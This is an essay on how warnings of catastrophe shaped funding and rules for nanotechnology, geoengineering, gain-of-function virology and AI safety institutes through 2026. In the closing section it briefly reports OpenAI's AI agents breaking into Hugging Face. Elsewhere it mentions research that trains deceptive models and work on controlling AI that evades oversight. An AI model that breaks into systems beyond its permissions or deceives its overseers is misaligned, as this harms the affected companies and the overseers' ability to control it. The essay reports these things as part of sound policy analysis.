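In 2004 Chris Phoenix and Drexler published *Safe Exponential Manufacturing*, which argued that molecular manufacturing did not need free-roaming replicators. A factory the size of a desktop printer, with tiny parts fixed in place, would be simpler and more efficient, so nobody would have a commercial reason to do the hard engineering that a runaway replicator would require. Drexler did not say grey goo was physically impossible, but he now thought the chief danger was deliberate use of the technology, especially for new weapons and in competition between states.

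Drexler wrote that grey goo had distracted people from these risks, and that the denials it provoked had hindered research. He still thought it would have been irresponsible to describe only the benefits. If he could start again, he would choose a duller name, such as "deliberately engineered dangerous self-replication", and describe factories sooner instead of swarms. His correction shows how hard it is to withdraw a vivid warning. Drexler complained that an Australian newspaper had reported him as saying there was nothing to fear from nanotechnology and, two sentences later, that it could produce powerful weapons.

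### Afraid of a frightened public

Many nanotechnologists thought their field was about to repeat the European dispute over genetically modified crops. The Dutch scholar Arie Rip examined this belief in *Folk Theories of Nanotechnologists* (2006), using "folk theory" to mean a generalization that guides what people do although nobody has checked it systematically. One such theory held that the public greets every new technology with "wow" and later turns to "yuck", as it supposedly had with modified crops. According to the physicist Richard Jones's summary of the article, *Quaint folk notions of nanotechnologists*, Rip thought this theory misrepresented the history of the crops and made the public seem more fickle than it is.

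Rip found that nanotechnologists believed the public was much more afraid of nanotechnology than surveys had shown. Many expected a film of *Prey*, Michael Crichton's 2002 novel about a murderous swarm of nanobots, to cause a major backlash. Rip called this fear of public fear "nanophobia-phobia".

The surveys support him. In *Imagining nanotechnology* (2005), Gaskell, Ten Eyck and colleagues asked people whether nanotechnology would improve their way of life. Half of the Americans and 29 per cent of the Europeans said yes, while 35 per cent of the Americans and 53 per cent of the Europeans didn't know. That leaves 15 per cent of Americans and 18 per cent of Europeans, some of whom probably expected no change rather than a worse life. In a 2004 survey of about 1,500 Americans, Michael Cobb and Jane Macoubrie asked which of five risks people most wanted to avoid. About one in eight chose the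 spread of self-replicating robots, while almost a third chose the loss of privacy to tiny surveillance devices. When Terre Satterfield and her colleagues combined 22 surveys in 2009, they found that people who thought the benefits outweighed the risks outnumbered those who thought the opposite by three to one.

By the time of these results, Joy's essay and Crichton's novel had been in circulation for years, but grey goo had not produced the mass fear that scientists expected. The warning had more effect on the scientists, who changed how they spoke and whom they associated with. The results don't prove that the nanotechnologists were foolish, because many people had never heard of nanotechnology and an accident could have changed their minds quickly.

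### Money to study nanoparticles

Much of the ordinary safety research concerned whether particles a few billionths of a metre across harm the lungs or the environment, a less dramatic danger than self-replicating machines. Toxicologists studied this because such small particles can behave differently from larger pieces of the same material. In 2003 the ETC Group, a Canadian campaign organization, demanded a moratorium on the commercial production of new nanomaterials.

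British newspapers reported that spring that Prince Charles was worried about grey goo, and in June the government asked the Royal Society and the Royal Academy of Engineering to study nanotechnology. Their July 2004 report found no sign that mainstream scientists or companies were trying to build self-replicating machines. It recommended that regulators treat nanoparticles as new substances, and that the government spend £5 million to £6 million a year for ten years on a centre to research their hazards. The government did not fund the centre. Jones writes in *Nanotechnology in the UK* that the government's response disappointed many people, and that its highest-level scientific advisers later reviewed its progress. In 2007 they found that it had spent only about £600,000 a year on research into these hazards.

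American spending grew faster. The figures below come from the initiative's budget reports and are not adjusted for inflation.

| Fiscal year | Environment, health and safety research, millions of dollars | All nanotechnology research, millions of dollars | Safety share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2005 | 35 | 1,200 | 2.9% |
| 2006 | 38 | 1,351 | 2.8% |
| 2007 | 48 | 1,425 | 3.4% |
| 2008 | 68 | 1,554 | 4.4% |
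| 2009 | 75 | 1,702 | 4.4% |

The early figures are somewhat too high. In 2008 the Government Accountability Office found that 22 of the 119 projects agencies had counted as safety research for 2006 were not mainly about risks. Even so, spending on safety roughly doubled in four years and grew faster than the programme as a whole. Research on ethics and society also expanded. Mody (2008) notes in *The larger world of nano* that this field barely existed before 2003 but had its own journal and professional society five years later.

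The grey goo warning probably did little to bring about the new funding for toxicology, because that money went to research on particles that companies were already making. Fear of another controversy like the one over genetically modified crops may have helped more. The Congressional Research Service's *The National Nanotechnology Initiative* (2011) still listed maintaining public confidence among the policy challenges. If officials funded toxicology partly to keep the public calm, their exaggerated fear of how the public would react helped safety research.

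### Whether the warning cost Drexler his field

Drexler blamed the scientists and officials who sought money for nanotechnology. In *Nanotechnology*, another 2004 article, he argued that they had redefined the field to exclude his part of it because they feared that public concern about the dangers would interfere with their funding. A passage by Smalley, which Drexler quoted in his open letter, supports this. In it, Smalley urged people not to let a "fuzzy-minded nightmare dream" scare them away from nanotechnology, and said that the national initiative should go forward.

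However, most experts had rejected the proposal before the scare. In March 1999, a year before Joy's essay, MIT Technology Review's *Will the Real Nanotech Please Stand Up?* reported that few chemists, physicists or materials scientists saw any evidence that assemblers would be possible. Many believers were computer scientists who simulated tiny gears but had no clear plan for building them. Donald Eigler, an IBM physicist studying the magnetism of individual atoms, said Drexler had had no influence on nanoscience. Drexler's approach therefore had little federal support to lose when the public began to hear about grey goo.

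Molecular manufacturing also failed to attract much money after a more favourable review. Despite the wording of the law, a National Research Council committee examined it in 2006, concluded that nobody could yet predict how well such systems would work, and recommended funding researchers who could produce experimental evidence. Keiper wrote in The New Atlantis in 2010 that no federal money had gone even to those basic experiments. This was slightly too strong, since the Pentagon's research agency had begun in 2008 to fund work on atomically precise construction on silicon by a group that included Zyvex, a company founded to build assemblers. IEEE Spectrum's *Is a Lack of Government Funding Holding Back Molecular Nanotechnology?* accepted that there might have been unscrupulous politics but doubted that money was the main obstacle. In Britain, a public research council funded the physicist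 Philip Moriarty to test whether a microscope tip could build diamond structures atom by atom. His group learned to manipulate single atoms on silicon but did not produce anything like an assembler.

Scientific doubt therefore probably explains most of the lack of funding, though the warning better explains the hostility. Scientists usually ignore a proposal that they think won't work, but grey goo gave them a reason to attack this one in public, before the idea frightened legislators. The warning may also explain why Smalley went from thinking that an assembler with the right tip could work to saying that it never would. Without the warning, Drexler might have got his feasibility study in 2003, but he probably wouldn't have got a large research programme.

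Smalley and his allies could protect their own funding by saying that the dangerous machine was impossible. That defence is harder to use against warnings about AI, because powerful AI systems already exist and the heads of leading companies have signed such warnings themselves. Researchers who test existing models for dangerous behaviour are less vulnerable to being dismissed than Drexler was. Those who study only hypothetical future systems are more vulnerable, since critics can still call their subject science fiction.

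## Solar geoengineering and research that makes viruses more dangerous

Some climate scientists study how to cool the Earth by reflecting sunlight, which is called solar geoengineering, and some virologists make viruses more dangerous to learn how a pandemic could start. Both groups hope to protect people, but their critics accuse them of creating a danger in order to study it, and think the research itself could lead to a catastrophe. Nanotechnologists could not be accused of this, because nobody has built the self-replicating machine that Drexler warned about.

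### The Harvard balloon

The best-known form of solar geoengineering imitates volcanic eruptions: aircraft could spread reflective particles in the stratosphere to cool the Earth. When Mount Pinatubo in the Philippines erupted in 1991, it put roughly 15 million tonnes of sulphur dioxide into the stratosphere, and the resulting haze cooled the Earth by about 0.5°C for two years. But the particles spread by aircraft might damage the ozone layer or shift rainfall, and if the spraying suddenly stopped, the warming the particles had held back would arrive within a few years.

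In 2014 researchers at Harvard University proposed the Stratospheric Controlled Perturbation Experiment, or SCoPEx, to check computer models of such particles against the real stratosphere. SRM360, a non-profit that tracks these experiments, says in *SCoPEx* that a balloon would have released between 100 grams and 2 kilograms of particles, mostly calcium carbonate, the main ingredient of chalk. Instruments on the balloon would then have measured how the particles spread. Pinatubo released billions of times more material.

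The balloon never flew. The team planned a first flight for June 2021 from Kiruna in northern Sweden, only to test the equipment, without releasing any particles. Kiruna lies in the homeland of the Saami, an Indigenous people. According to *Dimming the midnight sun?* (2023), nobody from the project consulted them, and they heard about the flight from an Indigenous network that campaigns against geoengineering. In the *Open letter requesting cancellation of plans for geoengineering related test flights*, the Saami Council and Swedish environmental groups complained about the lack of consultation and warned that the technology "entails risks of catastrophic consequences". At the end of March 2021, the state-owned Swedish Space Corporation, which runs the launch site, called off the flight.

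More than 30 Indigenous organizations then joined the Saami Council in asking Harvard to drop the whole project. The researchers suspended work in August 2023, and Harvard announced the end of SCoPEx in March 2024. Scientific American's *High-Profile Geoengineering Experiment Shuts Down* attributes the failure to opposition from environmentalists and Indigenous residents. But in Harvard's statement, *An Update on SCoPEx*, Shaw and Stock said the university would continue its other research on solar geoengineering.

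The team might have avoided some of this opposition. *Dimming the midnight sun?* contrasts SCoPEx with an Australian test of cloud brightening near the Great Barrier Reef, which went ahead after the researchers obtained the consent of a local Indigenous organization and took one of its observers along. According to the same study, the small size of the Swedish flight did not reassure anyone because Indigenous groups have learned that they can rarely stop a project once others have spent a lot of money on it. When in doubt, they therefore say no early, and they saw a harmless first flight as the best time to object.

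### Why critics oppose even harmless tests

The Saami Council's letter, whose signatories include Henriksen, Sandahl and Sundström, also called the Kiruna plans "a real moral hazard". Moral hazard means taking less care because you feel protected. If people think scientists can cool the planet later, they may feel less pressure to stop burning fossil fuels now. *'It's extremely controversial'* (O'Callaghan, 2026) quotes a climate scientist who says this fear kept the subject taboo for a long time.

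This fear is reasonable. In July 2026 a former adviser to President Trump suggested that Republicans should embrace the research partly because it might give fossil fuels a temporary lifeline (Hiar, 2026, *Trump ally floats Republican pitch for sun-blocking technologies*). But in a 2016 experiment, the economist Christine Merk and her colleagues found that people who had read about the technology did not buy fewer carbon offsets, and if anything bought more. That is good evidence about ordinary people, but an oil company or a government has more to gain from delaying emissions cuts than they do.

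Critics also ask who would control the technology, since a few countries could change the weather for everyone. The Saami Council wrote in its letter that nobody should develop it without full global consensus. The campaign for a Solar Geoengineering Non-Use Agreement, which academics launched in 2022, calls on governments to stop funding the research and to ban outdoor experiments.

Mark Symes, who runs Britain's public research programme on climate cooling, accepts that cutting emissions is the only lasting solution. But under current policies, the world would warm by at least 2.8°C, and Symes (2026) argues in *Exploring Climate Cooling* that any risk from research has to be weighed against the risks of that warming. Symes adds that without independent evidence, somebody might use the technology with little public scrutiny. Even a country that never wants to cool the planet may need to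 know what would happen if a neighbour tried.

This is a strong argument for research, but it does not address the worry about control. The British programme itself paid for three crisis simulations in which 35 academics, campaigners and policy experts played governments and other actors. ARIA's *Who decides?* (2026) reports that none of the three groups could agree on how to govern the technology. Nobody had agreed where research ends and use begins, and the players acting as governments used this to protect their own experiments.

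### A sprayer in Alameda

Marine cloud brightening is another way to reflect sunlight. Ships would spray fine sea salt into low clouds to make them whiter. In the spring of 2024, researchers from the University of Washington tested a sprayer on the deck of the USS Hornet, an aircraft carrier that is now a museum in Alameda, California. They sprayed salt water on six days, for less than three minutes at a time, to study the plume of droplets, and did not try to change any clouds.

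City officials had not known about the test. In early May they told the researchers to stop because the work violated the museum's lease. Experts hired by the city found "little to no risk" to residents or wildlife, but the council voted unanimously in June to end the experiment, according to the Alameda Post's *Council Votes Unanimously to End Climate Experiment*. One councillor complained that approving the experiment after the fact would reward the researchers for failing to disclose it. The project's head said the team had wrongly assumed that the ship's existing arrangements with the city covered their work.

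Warnings of catastrophe played some part. A lawyer from an environmental group told the council that nobody could test or undo the effects of geoengineering on a planetary scale, so small experiments were either unnecessary or uncontrolled. But the councillors' comments were mostly about secrecy and conflicting information, so contacting the city earlier might have helped the experiment more than any study of its safety.

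### State bans and the chemtrail theory

American state legislatures have gone much further than Alameda's council. Tennessee banned geoengineering in 2024, and Florida and Louisiana followed in 2025. *The Case Against Blanket Bans* (Hester and Segall, 2026) counts 133 bills in 38 states since 2023 against solar geoengineering, weather modification or both, though nearly all of them have failed.

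Many supporters of these bills believe in "chemtrails", the false theory that the white trails behind aircraft contain toxic chemicals sprayed in secret. About a tenth of Americans believe it. Hester and Segall write that anti-vaccination groups have coordinated campaigns for the bans. They also mention more ordinary motives, such as distrust of government and a feeling that nobody should alter the weather over other people's land without asking. Climate scientists' warnings about the side effects of geoengineering probably contributed little to support for the bills.

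Florida made some of this activity a felony with fines of up to $100,000. It also required public airports to file monthly reports on aircraft that might carry weather-modification equipment. By mid-2026 the state had recorded no violations.

Hester and Segall warn that many of the bills are so loosely written that they could apply to a student analysing cloud data or a professor running a climate model. They could also apply to cloud seeding, in which aircraft or ground stations release silver iodide to produce more rain or snow. States in the American West have paid for cloud seeding for decades. Five states that have proposed or passed bans have active cloud-seeding programmes. Wyoming Public Media (2026) reported that legislators in Wyoming, one of the five, dropped a ban in February 2026 while they moved ahead with money for cloud seeding.

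Florida's law is narrower than some of the failed bills. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Conspiracy Theories Are Not a Good Reason to Ban Geoengineering Research*, it covers releasing substances outdoors to affect the weather, climate or sunlight. Read literally, it does not cover research done on a computer, and it might not cover a two-kilogram release meant only to show how particles mix. But the ban could stop lawful research too, because university lawyers are unlikely to want to test its limits in court.

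Hester and Segall propose permits instead. Under their model law, states would regulate only outdoor releases of enough material to substantially affect the environment. In October 2026 Alaska's Kenai Peninsula Borough, with just under 60,000 people, began to require permits after a company's cloud-seeding tests surprised residents, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Climate Permitting Works* (2026). Segall, who wrote that article, presents the borough as a model for others, but one small local government is weak evidence of a trend.

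### More money, and a less secretive field

While American states were debating bans, Britain became one of the largest public funders of solar geoengineering research. In spring 2025 its Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a government body that backs high-risk projects, announced £56.8 million for 22 projects. Most do not involve outdoor experiments. One team flies drones through volcanic plumes, and another runs focus groups with people in the Philippines who live beside volcanoes.

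ARIA's procedure seems designed to prevent another Kiruna or Alameda. Before an outdoor experiment starts, the researchers must meet local residents, who can ask for changes. ARIA must also publish an independent assessment of the legal and environmental issues, and an outside committee must examine the plan. The committee cannot veto an experiment, but it may criticize ARIA's decisions in public. These steps take time, and a year after the announcement, three of the five planned outdoor experiments still had no site. By mid-2026 ARIA reported that only one had taken place, a test in northern Canada that pumped seawater onto sea ice to thicken it.

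The field has also become more respectable. In October 2026, more than 250 people from six continents met in Reykjavik for three days to discuss deliberate changes to the climate (Heatmap News, *Geoengineering's Closed-Door Coming-Out Party in Iceland*, 2026). Some mainstream environmental groups now openly call for more research (Hiar, *Behind closed doors, the politics of solar geoengineering are shifting*, 2026). The most likely reason is that the world is no longer on course to keep warming below 1.5°C.

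As with GM crops, opposition to solar geoengineering mainly deprived researchers of places to work outdoors, not of money. To someone who fears reckless use, it also hindered the wrong people. Harvard spent years submitting SCoPEx to an advisory committee and never released any chalk. Meanwhile Stardust, a company that hopes to sell sun-reflecting technology to governments, raised $60 million from investors in 2025.

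### Making bird flu spread through the air

Gain-of-function research gives a pathogen a new ability, such as infecting another species or resisting a drug. Much of it is routine, but some is frightening. In 2011 Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin separately altered H5N1 bird flu until it could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. H5N1 had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it, but it rarely passed between people.

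Fouchier and Kawaoka wanted to know whether bird flu could cause a pandemic and which mutations health officials should watch for. Their critics replied that a laboratory accident could start the pandemic the work was supposed to prevent. Their concern was plausible. Most experts think a flu strain that spread around the world in 1977 came from a laboratory or a vaccine trial, because it was almost identical to strains from the 1950s.

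An experiment that makes a virus more dangerous can itself be as dangerous as the thing it studies. A few escaped droplets of the altered virus might kill millions of people, whereas the two kilograms of chalk in the solar geoengineering experiment would have been too little to cool Sweden.

### The funding pause of 2014 to 2017

Flu researchers voluntarily stopped such experiments for a year in 2012. The American government paused its funding only after a series of accidents in the summer of 2014. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention may have exposed dozens of its staff to live anthrax, and it found that one of its laboratories had sent out a flu sample contaminated with H5N1. Workers also found forgotten vials of smallpox at the National Institutes of Health (NIH). That July a group of scientists, including the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, called for a halt to creating potential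 pandemic viruses until somebody had properly assessed the risks.

In October 2014 the White House paused new funding for research likely to make the flu, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful to mammals, or more contagious among them through the air. Studies of natural viruses could continue unless they were likely to have the same effect. The pause at first stopped 21 NIH projects, but the agency later let ten resume, five on flu and five on MERS.

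The rule covered useful projects such as Ralph Baric's work on MERS at the University of North Carolina. MERS had killed hundreds of people in the Middle East, but it does not naturally make mice ill. Baric was adapting the virus to mice so that scientists could test vaccines and drugs on them. The definition covered work that made the virus more harmful to mammals, including mice, even though adapting a virus to mice may well make it less suited to humans.

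In December 2017 the government lifted the pause and set up a special review for projects that could create more dangerous pandemic viruses. This time it exempted vaccine development and surveillance, such as collecting and sequencing wild viruses. Vaccine manufacturers often need flu strains that grow unusually fast, and making one counts as gain of function. The exemptions protected this work, but they also made the review easier to avoid. Over the next five years only a few projects went through it, and in 2023 the government's biosecurity advisers recommended ending the blanket exemptions.

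### The 2025 order

COVID-19 turned a specialists' dispute over gain-of-function research into a national one. Scientists still disagree about whether the virus came from animals or a laboratory, but many American politicians blame this research for the pandemic. Salgado (2026) calls a laboratory origin "almost certain" in *NIH Announces Policy to Prohibit Gain-of-Function Research*, an article for a conservative website.

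In May 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to stop funding "dangerous" gain-of-function research in countries such as China, and to suspend it elsewhere until the White House had written a new policy. The order covered any disease-causing agent or toxin, not only three viruses. To be covered, research had to involve one of seven listed outcomes, including drug resistance, a weaker immune response and a change in which species the agent infects. It also had to be capable of "significant societal consequences", a phrase that leaves much to officials' judgement.

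About half of the 40 projects that NIH suspended in 2025 concerned tuberculosis, according to Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese account of the dispute. Tuberculosis spreads slowly and is treatable, so it is unlikely to cause a sudden pandemic. But drug resistance was on the list, and scientists studying how the bacteria develop it may have to grow resistant ones. NIH also stopped some antibody research that had no direct connection with a pathogen.

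The order gave the White House 120 days to produce the new policy, but the White House took until July 2026. The policy bars federal funding for all seven kinds of work, and an independent board will assess projects that might qualify as one of them. Researchers who break the rules can lose their funding and become ineligible for new federal life sciences grants for up to five years. The 40 suspended projects remain on hold.

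SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026) notes that even some supporters of tighter regulation worry about the rules' vague wording. One of them, Lipsitch, helped lead the call for restrictions in 2014. He told reporters that the rules could turn out too lax or too strict. Gigi Gronvall, an immunologist at Johns Hopkins University, thinks they will discourage all research on infectious disease.

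The policy's ban on federal funding for creating "mirror life" is closer to what the scientists who warned about it wanted. Mirror life would consist of microbes built from mirror-image versions of the molecules in ordinary cells, and immune systems might not recognize them. In December 2024 a group that included researchers who had worked towards creating such microbes warned against doing so. Some scientists think it is too early for a ban, but it disrupts few existing projects because nobody has made a mirror microbe.

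The first suspension followed the accidents of 2014 and the second followed a pandemic, so warnings alone did not cause either. But politicians already had a name for the danger and a ready-made demand from the warnings, and the scientists who wrote that demand could not control how broadly others later applied it. Berg and his colleagues kept more control over the rules that followed Asilomar.

### Rules against a hazard and research on it

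Some AI safety research has the same awkward feature. Researchers may train a small model to deceive people so they can check whether their tests detect deception. Others try to get dangerous help from a model to find its weaknesses before criminals do. Laws against training deceptive AI or drawing out dangerous answers could make this work illegal, even if legislators passed them to make AI safer.

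The obvious remedy is to exempt safety research, but the virus rules show that such an exemption is hard to write. A short list of exempt activities would miss the next case like Baric's mice. But if the exemption covered anyone who claims a protective purpose, a company could describe training a more powerful model as a safety experiment, much as the governments in ARIA's simulations used the word "research".

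Under Hester and Segall's threshold, regulators don't have to judge motives, because they can weigh the particles. A similar threshold would suit AI research less well, because a model's size is only a rough guide to an experiment's risk. A small deceptive model in a closed laboratory resembles the two kilograms of chalk, while an experiment that brings out dangerous abilities in a very powerful model may be more like the altered bird flu. Somebody would have to review the riskier experiments individually and fairly quickly. The tuberculosis researchers whose grants NIH suspended in 2025 waited about a year just to learn what the new rules were.

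## Money and institutions for AI safety research since 2023

No government is known to have halted AI safety research under rules meant to control dangerous AI, as happened to American pathogen research in 2025 under rules meant to control dangerous pathogens. If louder warnings about AI have reduced support for safety research, the effect is more likely to appear in budgets, appointments, or limits on what public testing centres may publish.

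### The institutes founded in 2023

The British government first promised money in April 2023, before the extinction statement. It committed £100 million to a taskforce on foundation models, the large general-purpose systems behind chatbots. Ministers wanted the taskforce to help Britain build and use such models as well as make them safe. The promise came a month after thousands of people signed an open letter asking for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. In June, after the extinction statement, the government chose Ian Hogarth to lead the taskforce. He was an investor who had recently written a newspaper essay about the dangers of "God-like AI".

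The prime minister, Rishi Sunak, openly credited the warning in a speech on 26 October 2023. He quoted the statement, told people not to lose sleep over the risk, and announced an AI Safety Institute, which grew out of the taskforce. A week later, at a summit at Bletchley Park, 28 countries and the European Union signed a declaration that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". The statement can't have prompted the original £100 million, but it probably helped turn a programme partly about building AI into one for testing it.

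Warnings of extinction played a smaller part in the creation of the American institute. Vice-President Kamala Harris announced it in London on 1 November 2023, two days after President Biden signed a long executive order on AI. In the same speech, she argued that existing harms could also be "existential" for the people they hit, such as an old man who loses his health cover because of a faulty algorithm. Biden's deputy chief of staff told the Associated Press that the president had also watched a *Mission: Impossible* film about a rogue AI, which added to his worries. The institute started small, with Congress allowing it only up to $10 million for 2024.

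### The American reversal of 2025

Republicans promised in their 2024 platform to repeal Biden's order, which they said hindered innovation and imposed "Radical Leftwing ideas" on AI. President Trump revoked the order on his first day in office. In February 2025 Vice-President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that the AI future would not be won by "hand-wringing about safety".

Later that month Fortune (2025) reported that planned layoffs might end the AI Safety Institute, because most of its staff were still on probation. The institute survived, and the threat to it is weak evidence of hostility to its work. The administration was dismissing probationary staff across the government because they were the easiest to dismiss.

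In June 2025 the administration renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick gave as the reason that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security" (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*). He was complaining about regulation, not predictions of extinction. Vance's remark was closer to a backlash against people who warn of catastrophe, since it mocked a whole way of talking about AI. But the Republican Party had promised to deregulate AI well before his speech, partly because it disliked rules on bias, and it would probably have made that promise even if nobody had mentioned extinction.

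The new name also changed the centre's work less than the speeches suggested. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House told CAISI to test models for national security risks and called for investment in interpretability and in ways to control AI systems. Britain had already taken "safety" out of the name of its own body that February, renaming it the AI Security Institute (UK AISI). UK AISI dropped bias and free speech from its remit but kept studying weapons and loss of control.

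### The removal of Collin Burns

In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former OpenAI and Anthropic researcher, to lead CAISI. The White House removed him four days into the job, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. Transformer covers AI politics, and its main funder is Coefficient Giving, a foundation that also funds much AI safety research.

The Commerce Department said only that it had decided to go in a different direction. According to MeriTalk, the Washington Post reported that the White House acted after realizing that Burns had worked for Anthropic. The company was in open conflict with the administration by then. It had refused to give the Pentagon unrestricted use of its technology, and Pentagon head Pete Hegseth had declared it a "supply chain risk".

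Of the setbacks at CAISI, this one looks most like a backlash against people who warn of AI catastrophe. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed the extinction statement. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused the company of "fear-mongering" in October 2025, and Fortune (2025) reported the next month that he blamed "propaganda money" from safety funders for Americans' fear of AI. This hostility may have made the White House more willing to punish someone for having worked at Anthropic. However, the immediate quarrel with Anthropic was about military use of AI, and a researcher who had worked for any company in such a quarrel might have lost the post.

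CAISI also kept Paul Christiano as its head of AI safety. Christiano used to lead alignment research on language models at OpenAI, and in 2023 he said there was perhaps a 10 to 20 per cent chance of an AI takeover that left many or most humans dead. In March 2024 VentureBeat reported that some staff at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which houses the centre, had threatened to resign over his expected appointment because of his ties to effective altruism. The Biden administration appointed him anyway, and Transformer still listed him as head of AI safety in July 2026. This suggests that the White House has not tried to purge people who predict catastrophe, since Christiano would probably have been the first to go.

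### Tests the public can no longer read

In early May 2026, CAISI seemed to be gaining importance. Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to give the government early access to their models for CAISI to review, according to Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*. Later that month, the Commerce Department removed a description of these agreements from its website without explanation, according to Transformer.

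In June, the administration told CAISI to stop publishing its evaluations. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* relays the reasons that the Wall Street Journal gathered from unnamed sources. Officials wanted a pause while they carried out an executive order that Trump signed on 2 June. They were also increasingly worried that people could use models such as Anthropic's Mythos for cyberattacks or biological weapons. And they were fighting over responsibilities, as some officials thought the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing.

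The order asked companies to volunteer their models for government checks up to 30 days before release. It told the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the government's cybersecurity agency to develop classified tests of the models' hacking abilities. In the Office of Senator Budd's *CAISI Letter* (2026), Republican senator Ted Budd objected to the silence. He argued that published findings help outside researchers, and that CAISI's public reports had exposed security flaws in models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. His objection shows that CAISI has supporters in Trump's party who value it as a way to compete with China.

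The ban on publishing hurt safety research, but it doesn't fit either kind of backlash. Officials believed the danger was real and responded by making CAISI's tests secret. Nobody punished CAISI for raising an alarm, and the public didn't demand an end to its tests out of fear. Mythos's skill at hacking, which officials could see for themselves, seems to have alarmed them more than the distant prospect of extinction. According to Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026), Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent worried about what Mythos could do to the financial sector, and his concerns persuaded the White House chief of staff to help reopen contact with Anthropic.

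CAISI's findings carried little weight even inside the government. CAISI had apparently tested Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models only days before the Commerce Department used export controls to block them. Transformer reports that the tests had little influence on the decision, which came out of a struggle between presidential advisers and business leaders. Anthropic's safety report on the two models and OpenAI's report on GPT-5.6 each list several weaknesses that UK AISI found and none from CAISI.

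### No permanent head

Chris Fall, who had run the Department of Energy's science office during Trump's first term, replaced Burns but resigned in July after three months. A Commerce official told Axios that the appointment was always meant to be temporary, and Axios reported that the department expected to name a successor within weeks. The head of NIST, Arvind Raman, took over in the meantime. The reports of Fall's departure don't connect it with warnings of catastrophe.

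By November, CAISI still had no permanent head and had been renamed CAISSI, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relays an October report of a plan to move three of its senior officials to the White House. They would answer to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director and one of the officials who had told CAISI to stop publishing. A White House official attributed the plan to coordination problems with the Commerce Department.

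In November two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had asked the centre's staff to report to it informally. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reports that critics fear political appointees could soften findings to please AI companies, while others think the move could bring the centre more influence and money. Both could happen, because a White House that worries about AI has good reasons to keep its testers close and to control what they say in public.

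### Budgets on both sides of the Atlantic

In July 2026 CAISI had about $15 million for the year. Congress had provided $10 million, and the rest was half of a two-year loan from a government technology fund. According to Transformer, UK AISI had almost six times as much money and more than three times as many staff. The Associated Press puts CAISI's budget at about an eighth of UK AISI's because it leaves out the loan. Both comparisons imply a British budget of $80 million to $90 million.

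Several proposals would give the American centre more money. The figures below come from *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026), the House Appropriations Committee (2026), Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) and Transformer.

| Proposal | Millions of dollars a year | Progress |
|---|---|---|
| White House budget request for 2027 | 28 | Congress has yet to pass a 2027 budget |
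| House Appropriations Committee's plan for 2027 | up to 15 | Needs agreement with the Senate |
| AI Security and Innovation Act, 2027 to 2032 | 20 | House Science Committee approved it unanimously in June |
| Great American AI Act | 100 | Still a draft in July |

The two acts would only authorize spending, and Congress would have to provide the money separately. The House plan would also give CAISI a new task, running a grant programme on secure AI chips and ways to verify their location. Jay Obernolte, the Republican who sponsored the AI Security and Innovation Act, called its $20 million "insufficient" and proposed an amendment to raise it to $100 million, but withdrew it. Transformer attributes the withdrawal to a House rule that caps such increases.

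The White House request would raise CAISI's budget from $11 million to $28 million while cutting NIST's overall budget by more than a quarter, not counting projects that individual members of Congress had requested. Gates and Szakal, who work at NIST, presented the request a week after news broke that the administration had stopped CAISI from publishing. Its stated aims are to speed up innovation, spread American AI abroad and keep the country ahead of its competitors. But the money would also pay for tests of cyber, chemical and biological dangers, which are ordinarily considered safety research.

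None of these amounts is certain. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027* offers NIST $1.1 billion but gives no figure for CAISI. In November Congress was still negotiating, and the temporary law that keeps agencies running expires on 11 December, according to the Stand Up for Science Foundation's *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills*. So far, none of the main proposals would cut CAISI's budget, even though it would be an easy target for legislators who wanted to punish AI safety research for the warnings.

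### Donors, and where their money comes from

Private donors supported AI safety research before governments did. The field lost one of its largest funders in November 2022, when the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed because of fraud. This was the worst recent loss of private funding, and it was unrelated to public warnings about AI.

Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, gets most of its money from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. In early 2025, as the American government was abandoning the language of safety, it offered $40 million for technical safety research. It has also given $36 million to Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to keep AI systems under control even if they try to evade that control. Stan (2026) reports in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that OpenAI brought in Redwood as one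 of two outside investigators after OpenAI's own AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

METR, an independent evaluator that studies whether AI developers could lose control of their systems, has a wider range of donors. The donors it lists include large American foundations such as Pew and Packard, as well as UK AISI. METR says openly that humanity could lose control of AI and that it wants to help the world "avoid catastrophic mistakes." These donors evidently don't mind being associated with such warnings, though they may care more about METR's measurements than its view of the future.

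METR takes no money from AI companies and no donations from employees of the leading ones, although the companies give it free use of their models. Refusing this money protects METR's independence, but METR may therefore gain less than others from the next large source of donations, the wealth of people who own shares in AI companies.

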